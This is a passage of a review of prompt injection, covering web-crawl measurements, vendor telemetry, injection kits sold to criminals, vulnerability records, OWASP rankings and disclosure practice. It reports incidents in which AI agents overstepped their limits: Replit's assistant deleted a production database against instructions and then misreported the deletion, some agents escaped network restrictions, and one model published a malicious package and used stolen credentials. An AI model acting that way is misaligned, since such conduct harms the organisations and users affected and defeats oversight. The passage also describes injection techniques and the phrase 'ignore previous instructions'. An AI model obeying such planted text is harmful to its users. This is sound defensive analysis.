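The researchers class disruption as offensive and data protection as defensive, but the two overlap heavily. The collection covers 2,042 hosts, so at least 1,617 must appear in both of the first two rows. Many owners apparently try to protect their content by making a scraper produce rubbish. One text asks for random numbers and then declares that anyone who trains a model on the site gives up their own intellectual property.

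Injections that expose automated visitors are often useful to honest people. An employer who wants applications written by humans can post a job advert with a hidden instruction to include a particular phrase, and then look for that phrase in the replies.

Thirteen of the injections, fewer than one in a thousand, are designed to obtain secrets or a system's hidden instructions. Another 157 contain commands, such as ones to delete files or database tables, that could do serious harm if an agent had permission to run them.

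Most of the texts are copies or slight variations of each other. The researchers replaced details such as numbers with placeholders and grouped texts that shared most of their words. This produced 363 templates, 54 of which account for 95% of all injections. The most common one, a request for random numbers, occurs 3,504 times. Another, a request to repeat a fixed text forever, appears on 1,018 hosts, half of the total. A header called X-LLM appears on almost the same number of hosts (1,017), so a single operator or one widely copied server configuration may well be responsible for all of them.

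Khodayari and colleagues conclude that defenders can achieve a lot by blocking these few templates. They also report that 99% of the injections openly tell the model to drop its current task. Both results partly reflect their search method. Searching for variations of "ignore previous instructions" mostly finds texts that say so and misses subtler injections. Blocking the templates would stop the injections built from them, but the results are little evidence that it would protect against someone who writes a new text.

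The injections also tend to stay online. Of the affected Common Crawl pages for which the Internet Archive had older copies, 93% already contained an injection three months earlier and 66% a year earlier. These figures can't show whether injections are becoming more common, because the sample leaves out every page whose owner removed an injection before October 2025.

### Hidden text and its effect on models

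About 70% of the injections are in places a browser never displays, mostly headers, code comments, and data meant for search engines. The researchers opened the pages containing the rest in a browser in January 2026, but a third of these injections had disappeared. Of the 2,939 they could still examine, 2,703 (92%) were invisible to a visitor, usually because the text matched the background, lay behind another element, or fell outside the visible area. In total, about 87% of the collection was hidden from people.

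To test whether such text works, Khodayari and colleagues picked 100 different injections and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received every page in four forms: plain text, HTML code, the server's complete response including headers, and a structured snapshot of the displayed page. The models obeyed the injection in 81 of the 5,200 trials, or 1.6%.

Models complied most often with plain text, at a rate of 3.9%, compared with 1.1% for HTML and for snapshots and 0.2% for complete responses. The three smallest models obeyed in 8% of their plain-text trials, while larger models and commercial ones, including GPT-5.4, obeyed in 2.4% to 3.4% of theirs. The researchers attribute the higher plain-text rate to the loss of clues in the HTML that a passage was hidden, which converting the page to plain text removes.

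That is plausible, but the comparison between forms has two weaknesses. First, some inputs were too long for some models, so about 20% of the HTML trials and 26% of the complete-response trials ended in an error, and a model that produces no summary can't follow the injected instructions either. Second, an injection in a header reaches the model only in the complete response, so some of the low rates for other forms may come from pages where the model never saw the injection.

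In six trials, a model warned about the injected instructions in a page but still followed them, for example by switching to German. A warning in the output therefore does not prove that the model ignored the instructions.

All these rates are far below those in red-team tests, where attackers tune their text to the model. Most of the web injections were one fixed sentence written for any machine that might read the page. The trials also involved only summaries, so they don't show what an agent with tools would have done.

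### Google's scan

In April 2026, Google published the results of its own scan of Common Crawl, whose monthly editions each contain two to three billion pages. Google first searched for a range of well-known phrases, then Gemini and human reviewers checked the matches.

The reviewers found much the same mixture as Khodayari and colleagues. Some injections were pranks, such as invisible text that changes an assistant's tone. Others were meant to make assistants recommend one business over others, and some of these looked as if marketing software had generated them. Others were meant to keep AI systems out, including one that tried to lure them to a page that sends an endless stream of text. Google also describes harmless requests from site owners to include useful context in any summary of their page, which would still count as injection under a strict definition.

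Google found a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files. Most looked like experiments by individual site owners, and hardly any used the more capable methods researchers published in 2025. Since both teams searched Common Crawl with similar phrases, their agreement is good evidence about the open web but no evidence about other places.

Google repeated the scan on several editions and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. It takes this as a sign that attackers are becoming more interested. But it gives no counts, so the rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. With so few malicious cases, one new site with many pages could account for the whole increase.

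### What security companies can see

Security companies also report injections found in their *telemetry*, the data their products send back. They can see things that a web archive doesn't contain, but each sees only its own customers' traffic or the pages its systems visit, and each sells protection against what it reports.

Unit 42 has published the clearest case of a criminal using indirect injection. In December 2025 it found a page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 hidden attempts to get an AI ad reviewer to approve the page. The page's creator shrank some of the text to zero size, moved some off the screen, and encoded or split up other parts so that a simple filter would miss them. One version appeared only after a script ran, so a scanner that read only the page's source would not find it. Labels in the code named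 the techniques. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled a working ad reviewer.

Unit 42's report describes twelve other cases besides this one and gives percentages for its telemetry as a whole. The most common aim was making the model produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past content moderation (9.5%). Unit 42 doesn't state how many pages these percentages are based on, so readers can't use them to work out how common such attacks are on the web.

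In Unit 42's data, 37.8% of injections were in plain view, compared with under 2% in the crawl by Khodayari and colleagues. The crawl counted thousands of headers, which accounts for part of the gap. Differences in how the two studies found pages may explain more of it, but Unit 42 doesn't describe how it found them in enough detail to tell.

Unit 42 rates an attack's severity by the attacker's intent, not by its chance of success. A hidden instruction for an AI to delete its database therefore counts as critical, even on a small website that an agent with a database to delete may never visit.

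Sewani examined ten live sites that Forcepoint's systems had flagged for four trigger phrases. One page contained complete instructions for sending $5,000 to a PayPal account. Unit 42 also lists that page. An instruction to write the word "cabbage" five million times appears both in Unit 42's list and in the collection by Khodayari and colleagues. Adding up the cases from different reports would therefore count some of them twice.

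Several of Sewani's ten examples look less threatening than his descriptions suggest. One asks for a poem about corn, and another tells the model to repeat the word "cows". A third demands an API key but also tells the model not to reveal "the flag", which is what security competitions call the hidden answer to a puzzle. Sewani takes the shared wording on different sites as a hint of organised tooling. Copying is a simpler explanation, because many ordinary site owners use the same few templates.

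Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (July 2026) draws on the prompts that the company's products inspect. The share of short prompts flagged as containing malicious content stayed about level in the first months of 2026, but the share of long prompts flagged rose roughly fivefold between March and May, to nearly 1%. Check Point infers that indirect injection is increasing, because an agent's prompts become long when they include web pages and documents.

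The trend fits that explanation, but length is only an indirect sign of where the text came from. The report gives rates without counts. It describes the May figure as a share of everything observed, yet its chart shows separate rates for short and long prompts, so the 1% may apply only to long ones. A change in the detector or in the mix of customers could also have changed the rate. Long prompts can trigger false alarms too, because an agent that reads an article about prompt injection adds the article's suspicious phrases to its prompt.

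Attackers' goals also vary with where the attacks are observed. In the attacks Check Point reviewed from late 2025, the most common goal was to extract the application's hidden instructions, but only 9 of the 15,387 web injections attempted this. Someone who types into a chatbot can read its answer, while the author of a web page would usually need a way to have the answer sent back.

### Injection tools for sale

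Criminals have begun to sell software that writes prompt injections. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes offers from closed forums, with subscriptions starting at about $150 a month. The tools produce emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages that contain hidden instructions.

The email tool hides its instructions by making the text the same colour as the background. The calendar tool disguises its instructions as a meeting agenda. Some calendars add an invitation before the recipient accepts it, so an assistant that summarises the day's meetings can read the text without any action by the user. Proofpoint's example contains instructions to upload data to the attacker and then delete the instructions themselves. Sellers also plan to place injections in advertisements, for instance in the image descriptions that web pages provide for blind visitors.

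Conventional virus scanners are little help here. Proofpoint submitted one of the PDFs to VirusTotal, a service that runs a file through many scanners, and none flagged it. The file contained no malicious code, only an instruction for a machine to send spreadsheets to an address. Proofpoint doubts that every tool works as advertised, because the instruction was in a part of the PDF that an agent might never process.

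These offers show that criminals expect to find buyers, but not that anyone has used the tools successfully. Proofpoint has not seen such emails regularly or in large numbers. It suspects that criminals have little reason to change, because deceiving people still works well. Later articles, such as eSecurity Planet's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, rely on Proofpoint's July 2026 report and so add no independent evidence.

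Check Point describes how the criminal market for unrestricted chatbots such as WormGPT grew and then shrank as buyers found them technically weak. An injection generator could disappoint its buyers in the same way, but it would still lower the skill needed to attempt an attack, and an email costs almost nothing to send.

### Places the searches don't reach

Common Crawl leaves out pages behind a login and sites that forbid crawling, including most social media. Google has announced a separate study of injections there, but it doesn't seem to have appeared yet. No public search covers private mailboxes, shared company documents or customer-support systems, where agents often have the most valuable access.

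The little evidence available suggests that injections can be much more common where the author has something to gain. Search Engine Journal reports a study from May 2026 that examined 196,682 résumés and found hidden injections in about 1% of them. That is more than a thousand times the rate for web pages, although a rate per résumé and a rate per web page are hardly comparable. Applicants know that software may read their résumés and exactly what result they want from it.

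The same article reports that in February 2026 Microsoft found 31 companies hiding injections behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. When a visitor clicked the button, the hidden text tried to add the company to the assistant's memory, a form of memory poisoning used for marketing.

Even on public pages, a search for English phrases misses injections that are in other languages, inside images or in new wording. The email in the EchoLeak attack read like a message to a person, so a search for phrases addressed to AI systems would probably have missed it. A site can also recognise an AI agent and show the injection only to it, in which case Common Crawl's copy of the page would not contain it.

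None of these searches shows what an agent did after reading the text. A page can carry an injection for years without any model following it, and a single successful email attack may leave no public trace. Only the company that runs the agent can link an injection to the agent's actions, and only if it keeps both the text the agent read and the tool calls that followed.

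## Vulnerability identifiers, risk lists and incident records

Security staff can't test every product, so they rely on shared records of flaws, attacks and harm. A CVE number identifies a flaw in a particular product, and a CWE number identifies a type of flaw. GitHub advisories and OSV list the package versions that a flaw affects. MITRE ATLAS describes attackers' techniques, OWASP ranks risks, and incident databases record events. Engineers designed the oldest of these records for ordinary software, and prompt injection fits them badly.

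### Flaws, weaknesses and versions

A CVE number, such as CVE-2025-32711, identifies a specific flaw so that vendors, researchers and customers can refer to the same one. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities assign the numbers, and many large vendors assign them for their own products. Each number's entry names the product, describes the flaw and usually includes a severity score.

CWE, the Common Weakness Enumeration, classifies the mistake behind the flaw. CWE-77, for example, is *command injection*, in which a program puts outside input into a command without making it safe first. A CWE category helps developers know what to look for in their own code, but it doesn't show which program to update.

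A GitHub advisory names the affected package, its registry and the range of affected versions. OSV, an open database and file format that Google started, holds similar information in a form that a program can compare with a project's lock file. Version lists also work well for malicious packages, because a company can quickly check whether it has installed a bad version. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* describes postmark-mcp, an MCP server that had fifteen clean versions before its publisher added a line of code that sent data out.

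Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, examined how well GitHub's advisories cover LLM software. They searched the advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for words such as "llm", "openai" and "mcp", and found 295 matches. About a fifth had no fix when they collected the data. Advisories have no field that shows whether a package involves LLMs, so the researchers had to review all 133 affected packages by hand. They found that 35 of the 295 advisories concerned software unrelated to LLMs.

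The most common weakness was code injection, with 24 cases. Command injection and *unsafe deserialisation* (loading untrusted saved objects, such as pickle files) followed with 22 each. Shifat and colleagues found no new type of coding mistake specific to LLM systems. This finding is probably right for these packages, but it is weaker evidence about LLM systems as a whole, because a problem usually gets an advisory only if some package contains faulty code that its maintainers could fix.

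### Prompt injection has no version number

A CVE entry is most useful when a flaw appears in one version of a product and a later version fixes it. Prompt injection works because language models in general can mistake data for instructions, and no update has removed this weakness. A CVE entry can therefore describe only what a particular product lets an injection do.

Help Net Security gives two examples from coding agents. In Cursor (CVE-2026-22708), an attacker could tamper with the environment where the agent ran its commands, so that a harmless command such as `git branch` delivered the attacker's code. Cursor ran commands on its approved list without asking the user, which made the attack easier. In OpenAI's Codex CLI (CVE-2025-59532), the agent's own output could change the limits of its sandbox. Vendors can fix flaws like these, but the model may still follow injected instructions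 afterward.

The CWE label often leaves out the model's part in an attack. Shifat and colleagues describe an advisory in which an attacker's text influences the arguments a model writes for a tool, and the system passes them on to be executed. "Command injection" correctly labels this flaw, but someone who searches the records for prompt injection may not find it. The researchers read 100 randomly chosen advisories for LLM-related packages and judged that 18 involved prompt injection. CWE added an entry for prompt injection (CWE-1427) in 2024, but it wasn't among the ten most common weaknesses in the 295 advisories.

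Flaws in hosted services may never get a CVE number. Once the provider has repaired its own servers, customers have nothing to install, so the provider has little need to publish an entry. Microsoft did give EchoLeak a CVE number, although it had already fixed the flaw for everyone. A vendor can also decide that a reported behaviour isn't a flaw, as Anthropic did when Ox Security reported how much "always allow" permits in Claude Code. The absence of CVE entries is therefore weak evidence that an AI product is safe.

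### The backlog at the US database

For years, the US standards institute NIST added a severity score, a list of affected products and other details to every CVE entry in its National Vulnerability Database (NVD). NIST calls this work *enrichment* and has had a backlog of it since early 2024. NIST (2026) reports that it enriched nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. But submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in the first three months of 2026 they were almost a third higher than in the same months of 2025.

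On 15 April 2026, NIST stopped trying to enrich every entry in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, it now prioritizes flaws that the US cybersecurity agency CISA knows attackers have exploited, and flaws in software that the federal government uses or that a 2021 executive order defines as critical. Other new entries still appear in the database, but NIST doesn't schedule them for enrichment. It also moved its backlog from before 1 March 2026 into the "Not Scheduled" category. Users can email NIST to request enrichment of a particular entry, which it will do as resources allow.

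NIST also no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the organisation that submitted the entry has supplied one. Microsoft and NIST gave EchoLeak different scores, but for a similar flaw today a customer might see only the vendor's score.

These changes matter for LLM software because much of it is new and comes from small projects. If no federal agency uses an agent framework, NVD may leave a flaw in it unenriched indefinitely, even if the flaw lets an attacker run code. A company that sorts its alerts by NVD score should therefore treat a missing score as unknown, not low. It can often get the affected versions from GitHub or OSV.

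### Techniques and events

MITRE, the American non-profit that runs the CVE and CWE programmes, also maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, including indirect prompt injection. Security teams can use ATLAS to describe different attacks in the same terms or to check which techniques their monitoring would miss. It doesn't show whether a particular product is vulnerable or how often attackers use a technique.

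Incident databases record events. The AI Incident Database, for example, collects reports, many from the news, of harm in which an AI system played a part. Such databases can include cases without an attacker, as when Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database in 2025 despite instructions to change nothing. The assistant also invented thousands of records and falsely claimed that nobody could undo the deletion. The incident was serious, but it doesn't point to a flaw in a particular software version.

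An event gets into these databases only if someone notices it and makes it public. A company may never learn that its assistant leaked a few emails, and if it does, it may prefer to keep quiet.

### EchoLeak in each record

EchoLeak, an attack in which an email made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak private data, appears differently in each record. The table separates entries that Microsoft or OWASP published from categories whose definitions the case fits.

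| Record | What it can hold about EchoLeak | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| CVE | CVE-2025-32711, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot | Published entry |
| CWE | An injection weakness, with CWE-1427 the closest to the model's part in it | Fits the definition |
| GitHub advisories and OSV | No package version to list, because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers | Follows from what these records hold |
| MITRE ATLAS | Indirect prompt injection, followed by exfiltration | Fits the definition |
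| OWASP's LLM list (2026) | Prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and improper output handling | Fits the definitions |
| OWASP's agentic list | Agent goal hijack | OWASP's own example |
| Incident databases | A demonstration by researchers, with no known victim | Follows from the known facts |

EchoLeak fits three of the ten risks on OWASP's LLM list. One of them, improper output handling, now explicitly covers software that automatically loads outside images or links named in a model's answer, which is how the data left Copilot. Counts of cases by category therefore depend on whether the person counting files EchoLeak under its cause, its effect or the way the data got out.

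### How OWASP ranked the risks in 2026

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation best known for its lists of the ten most important security risks in various kinds of software. It published the third version of its list for LLM applications in August 2026. Earlier versions relied entirely on practitioners' judgement, but this one also used incident records (OWASP, 2026).

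Steve Wilson, who co-chairs the project, explained the method to ReversingLabs. The project gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Of these, 6,639 (86%) had enough detail for automatic classifiers to sort them by risk. The practitioners' vote counts for three quarters of the result and the incident data for one quarter. The project's leaders gave the vote more weight because the list is meant to reflect a consensus, and they didn't want one year of imperfect data to overturn it.

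An entry in a vulnerability database shows that someone found a flaw, often a researcher who reported it before anyone exploited it. Many of the 6,639 records therefore don't describe actual incidents, and the total is not a count of attacks.

Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) compares the new ranking with the previous one:

| Risk | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 |
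| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency (more permissions or autonomy than the task needs) | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption (runaway use of computing power or money) | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in the search behind retrieval) | 8 | 9 |
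| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 |

Prompt injection ranked first in the vote but would not have made the top ten on incident data alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident data.

An invented example shows how much the weights matter. Suppose each risk gets a score from 0 to 10 for votes (*V*) and another for incidents (*I*):

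total = 0.75 × *V* + 0.25 × *I*

Risk A worries practitioners but rarely appears in the records (*V* = 9, *I* = 2). Risk B worries them less but appears often (*V* = 6, *I* = 9). Under OWASP's weights, A ranks higher, by 7.25 to 6.75. With equal weights, B would rank higher, by 7.5 to 5.5. A ranks higher only if the vote counts for more than 70% of the total. Under OWASP's weights, a one-point lead in the vote offsets a three-point lead in the incident data.

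OWASP's calculation must differ from a weighted average of the vote and incident ranks. Invicti describes sensitive information disclosure as the one risk on which votes and incidents fully agree. If it came second in both, its average rank is 2. Prompt injection came first in the vote and eleventh at best in the incident data, so its weighted average is at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, and disclosure would have taken first place.

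OWASP may have used a finer measure, such as each risk's share of the votes, which would give more weight to a large lead in the vote. ReversingLabs' account supports this, since in it the weighting determines every final rank. But Invicti's main explanation for prompt injection's first place is that good defences keep the incident count low. That sounds more like a judgement made after the calculation.

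### Why the records contain so few injections

OWASP calls this explanation the "defense effect" and argues, in a passage that Infosecurity Magazine quotes, that "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Alternatively, practitioners may overrate the risk. The low count fits both explanations, so it doesn't favor either one.

One weakness of the defence effect as a theory is that it could be used to explain away almost any low number. Companies also work hard to keep sensitive data private, yet disclosure ranks high in the same records, so effort alone evidently doesn't keep a risk out of the databases.

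Red-team tests also cast doubt on defences as the main explanation for the gap, since adaptive attackers beat every defence that Nasr and colleagues tested. Wilson himself told ReversingLabs that attackers' techniques are improving faster than models learn to detect them. Permissions and other limits around the model could still be preventing harm, but nobody has shown that they are common enough to explain the gap.

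The same tests suggest that the danger is real, since attackers who try hard can often hijack an agent. But few criminals seem to be trying. Hardly any of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web were meant to steal data, and Proofpoint has not regularly seen malicious emails that contain injections. If that is why the count of incidents is low, it could rise quickly once more criminals start trying.

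The way OWASP sorted the records may also matter. Shifat and colleagues read a sample of 100 advisories and found that prompt injection was the third most common of OWASP's ten risks. They allowed several labels per advisory, and by their counts 13 of the 18 prompt injections also involved excessive agency or improper output handling. If OWASP's classifiers gave each record only one label, they could have put many such cases under those other risks. Neither Invicti nor ReversingLabs says whether a record could have more than one label, or how often the classifiers were wrong.

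The two samples cover different sources, so the comparison isn't proof. Still, a shortage of attackers and gaps in the records explain the low count at least as well as good defences do. Invicti therefore overstates the evidence when it says that low incident counts mean the defences are working. To test that claim, companies would have to publish how many injections they received, how many they blocked and how many got through, ideally for systems with and without a given defence.

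Visibility probably also helps explain why misinformation is so common in the incident data. A person who gets a wrong answer can notice it and complain, while the theft of an email may leave no trace its owner would see.

Prompt injection therefore ranks first mainly because of expert judgement about how much damage it could do. That ranking is a good reason to limit what an agent can access, but it doesn't help much in estimating how many attacks a company will face next year.

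### The agentic list

OWASP published a separate list for agents in December 2025. The LLM list covers models used as one component of an application, while the agentic list covers models that act, with tools and memory. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, describes the ten entries and gives a real case for most of them.

| Entry | What goes wrong | OWASP's example |
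|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | Hidden text redirects the agent | EchoLeak |
| ASI02 Tool misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool destructively | Amazon Q |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | Leaked credentials let the agent exceed its intended scope | None |
| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Someone poisons a component that the agent loads while running | GitHub MCP |
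| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | Ordinary language leads to running code | AutoGPT |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | Stored text changes later behaviour | Gemini's memory |
| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | Forged messages misdirect other agents | None |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | One false signal spreads through automated systems | None |
| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | A convincing explanation leads a person to approve something harmful | None |
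| ASI10 Rogue agents | The agent acts against its instructions without an attacker | Replit |

The categories overlap here too. OWASP files the GitHub MCP case under supply chain, but nobody had tampered with GitHub's server. The attacker placed the text in a public issue, which makes the case an indirect prompt injection. Help Net Security reports that OWASP links prompt injection to six of the ten entries. Prompt injection is a common way to start an attack, and most of the entries describe what happens afterwards.

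SC Media reports that an appendix to the 2026 LLM list maps the list's ten risks to nine other frameworks, including MITRE ATLAS. A company that already uses one of these frameworks can use the appendix to translate between it and the list. Invicti adds that the nine include CWE and the agentic list, and that the appendix states which version of each framework it refers to, so the links stay correct when a framework changes.

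### The quarterly round-ups

The lists change slowly, so OWASP also publishes a round-up of exploits and incidents every quarter. The round-up for the third quarter of 2026 highlights three cases, according to SC Media's summary, which was produced in partnership with OWASP. One is the pair of software worms Mini Shai-Hulud and Miasma. In the other two, agents being evaluated broke into other companies' systems.

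In July, OpenAI's agents escaped their network restrictions and ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines. In another case, an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious package to PyPI, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 systems. One of these belonged to a security scanner that had installed the package automatically. The model then used credentials from the scanner to get into a security vendor's infrastructure.

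The round-ups are useful for finding cases that have no CVE number, but less useful for counting incidents, because their periods don't match calendar quarters. OWASP's first round-up of 2026 runs from 1 January to 11 April, and the one for the third quarter includes worms that spread in May and June. Adding up the quarters without checking the date of each event could count some events twice. The round-ups also mix criminal attacks, researchers' demonstrations and accidents during testing, so a rise in the total wouldn't necessarily mean more crime.

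### Counting advisories by project

OWASP's 2026 report on the state of agentic security tracks 53 projects, 28 of them coding agents. Help Net Security lists the five with the most security advisories:

| Project | Advisories |
|---|---|
| n8n | 57 |
| Claude Code | 22 |
| AutoGPT | 15 |
| Dify | 13 |
| Roo-Code | 11 |

The advisories don't show that n8n is the least secure of the five. An advisory appears only if someone looks for a flaw and reports it, and the project is willing to publish it, so a project may have none because no one has looked. Popular projects attract more researchers. Careful teams also publish flaws they find themselves, while careless ones may fix them quietly or not at all.

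The projects also differ in size and purpose. n8n connects business software and works without a language model, which is why Shifat and colleagues put it among packages that are only possibly related to LLMs. Some of its 57 advisories may therefore not involve agents. An agent that runs on its maker's servers may have few advisories because the maker can fix it without asking users to update.

The figures need checking, because the same article repeats the mistaken claim that the LiteLLM package delivered hackerbot-claw. Each project's advisories are public on GitHub. A buyer learns more from reading them than from counting them, especially about how serious the flaws were, how long the project took to fix them, and whether the same mistake keeps recurring.

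## Where new findings appear and how reliable each source is

A new attack usually becomes public in stages. The person who finds it tells the vendor, the vendor changes something, and the finder writes a blog post. A preprint, a conference talk and a reviewed paper may follow, and the attack may later appear as an example in a risk list. The early sources are fast, but few people have checked them. By the time reviewers have approved a paper, vendors have often replaced the models tested in it.

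| Source | Rough delay after discovery | Who checks it | What it tends to leave out | Author's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private report | Days | The vendor's staff | The public sees none of it | A fix, credit, a reward |
| Vendor's fix or bulletin | Weeks to months | Usually nobody outside the company | How the attack worked, who was exposed | The vendor's reputation |
| Researcher's post | Until the vendor has had its time, often months | Readers, after publication | Failed attempts | Reputation, and sales if the employer sells protection |
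| Preprint | Months | Moderators, for topic and form only | Independent replication | Being first |
| Conference talk | Up to a year | A committee that selects proposals | Much of the data | Reputation, the employer's marketing |
| Reviewed paper | Six months to two years | Several researchers in the field | Current models | Academic careers |
| Risk list | Months to years | Volunteers and public consultation | Details of each case, and how often it happens | Contributors' employers may sell related products |

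### Private reports, embargoes and bounties

In *coordinated disclosure*, a researcher reports a flaw privately and keeps the details secret until the vendor has had time to fix it. This period of secrecy is called the *embargo*. Many researchers announce a deadline in advance, often the 90 days that Google's Project Zero team made popular, because vendors have less reason to hurry without one. Many vendors pay a *bug bounty*, a reward for a valid report.

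The arrangement works best when a complete fix is coming, and for prompt injection there may not be one. Håkon Måløy found that hidden instructions in a document could make Microsoft's Copilot for Word copy them into new documents. Willison reports that Microsoft had 144 days to work on the problem, and that when the attack became public in July 2026, no mitigation covered the whole class of attacks. A researcher in that position can either publish an attack that still works or leave customers uninformed for as long as the vendor chooses.

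Keeping quiet doesn't reliably protect customers either. Adnan Khan believes someone found his test of the attack on Cline and used it before the company acted.

### Three bounties and no advisory

The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes what can happen when vendors don't treat an injection as a full vulnerability. In October 2025 the researcher Aonan Guan told Anthropic that the title of a pull request could hijack Claude Code Security Review, an agent that checks proposed code changes, and make it reveal credentials. Anthropic found that the attack could also reach GitHub tokens. In November it raised the attack's severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10 and paid Guan $100. It expanded the security advice in its documentation but published no advisory and assigned no CVE number.

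Guan found similar flaws in Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. GitHub first replied that the flaw was a "known issue" that it could not reproduce, then paid him $500 in March 2026. Google also paid him, but The Next Web doesn't give the amount. Neither company published an advisory.

Guan described the attacks in *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) on 15 April, about six months after his report to Anthropic. Lyons (2026) quotes him in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* as certain that some users are "pinned to a vulnerable version". A company that pins its versions depends on advisories to learn when it must update, but there were none for these attacks, so its vulnerability scanner had nothing to match either.

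The vendors have a reasonable argument, since an advisory can't point to a version free of prompt injection. Gavish (2026), writing for Google in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says that prompt injection isn't a problem a company solves and then leaves behind. But a columnist complained in April 2026 that AI vendors dismiss flaws in their own products as "expected behavior", in a press column copied by the aggregator ThreatCluster.

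The vendors' argument applies better to the model than to the product. These agents were software with version numbers, and a vendor can change which credentials the agent can read or where it may post its output. A later flaw of this kind did get an identifier. According to Claude Marketplaces' *Auto mode becomes Claude Code's default* (2026), researchers at the Black Hat conference that August disclosed CVE-2026-54316, which could let a GitHub issue leak a Claude Code key. Its severity score was also 9.4.

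Bounties are a poor guide to whether a finding is correct or important. Anthropic paid $100 for a flaw it considered critical. In July 2026 it paid Ayush Paul nothing for a way to make Claude leak a user's name, home city and employer, saying its own staff had already found the problem. Willison reports that Anthropic has since blocked that method. Bounty programmes commonly pay only the first finder, but an outsider can't check whether the vendor's staff were first.

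### Researchers' own posts

Johann Rehberger, who writes as wunderwuzzi on the blog Embrace The Red, finds many of the attacks he describes. In August 2025 he published a series on flaws in AI products. According to its site, the series names unresponsive vendors to hold them accountable and calls for faster fixes. Willison notes in *The Summer of Johann* that each post records how the disclosure went, and that in many cases the vendor had not fixed the problem. These accounts are often the only public record of a vendor's response, but they give only Rehberger's side.

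Rehberger was still publishing in 2026, and one of his posts from that August shows how informal checking works. Anthropic had recently made auto mode the default in Claude Code for most subscribers. It had also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test its newest models in auto mode, and none of the 720 attempts across 72 scenarios succeeded. That result is still compatible with attacks succeeding in about 4% of such scenarios. On 8 August, Willison wrote that he wanted more independent confirmation. On 27 August, Willison reported that Rehberger had found an attack that, by Rehberger's own estimate, worked 80% of the time.

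Three days later, Willison added a correction after a reader pointed out that the agent ran hostile code without following a hidden instruction, so this wasn't a classic prompt injection. Rehberger's result therefore doesn't contradict the 720 failures, which came from tests of something else. It does show that auto mode can let an agent run malware, which may be just as bad for a customer. A journal would have needed months to print such a correction, but someone who read the post only on the first day would have missed it.

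Willison mostly comments on other people's work and links to it, so his blog is a good place to find primary sources. He also covers news quickly, and mentioned the LiteLLM compromise on 24 March 2026, the day it happened. His site listed new articles up to 28 November 2026. His stake in the subject is mainly his reputation, since he named prompt injection and has publicly predicted a disaster with coding agents in 2026, although he writes that he would dearly like to be wrong.

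Bruce Schneier's blog covers security in general, and its posts on this subject are often short. On 31 July 2026 Schneier wrote that preventing prompt injection is known to be impossible in the general case, and linked to a paper. The first commenter objected that the paper concerns jailbreaks and doesn't prove the claim. The claim may still be true, but readers have to open a linked source to see whether it supports what the post says.

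### Preprints, talks and reviewed papers

Most academic work on these attacks appears first on arXiv, a public preprint server, in its cryptography and security listing, which adds papers every working day. Moderators check that a submission is on topic and looks like research, but not whether its results are right. Some errors that a reviewer might catch therefore remain, such as the three different counts of multistage attacks in the paper by Brodt and colleagues. Authors can replace a preprint with a corrected version, so anyone who cites a figure should note which version it came from.

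Some researchers publish a short, readable account alongside the preprint. Ye and colleagues did so for their work on role confusion, and Willison quotes their finding that a slight change of style cut the average attack success rate from 61% to 10%. A reader who wants to use those percentages needs to read the paper to find out which attacks and models the averages cover.

Black Hat and DEF CON take place in Las Vegas every August. Their committees choose talks from written proposals and don't repeat the experiments. Some findings are first published in these talks, as CVE-2026-54316 was, and some researchers hold results back for months to present them there. A demonstration shows that an attack can work, but it seldom shows how often the attack fails.

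USENIX Security, also in August, and NDSS, in February, are academic conferences where several researchers review each paper before acceptance. Reviewers look for missing comparisons and unsupported conclusions but rarely rerun experiments. At USENIX Security, a separate committee can examine the code and data. Review takes time, so the results can be out of date by publication. Liu and colleagues collected agent skills in January 2026 for a paper at USENIX Security that August, which is fast by academic standards. Spracklen and colleagues' study of invented package names appeared there in 2025 but tested models from 2024 or earlier. Reviewed papers are therefore more reliable about methods and causes than about an attack's current success rate.

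### Risk lists

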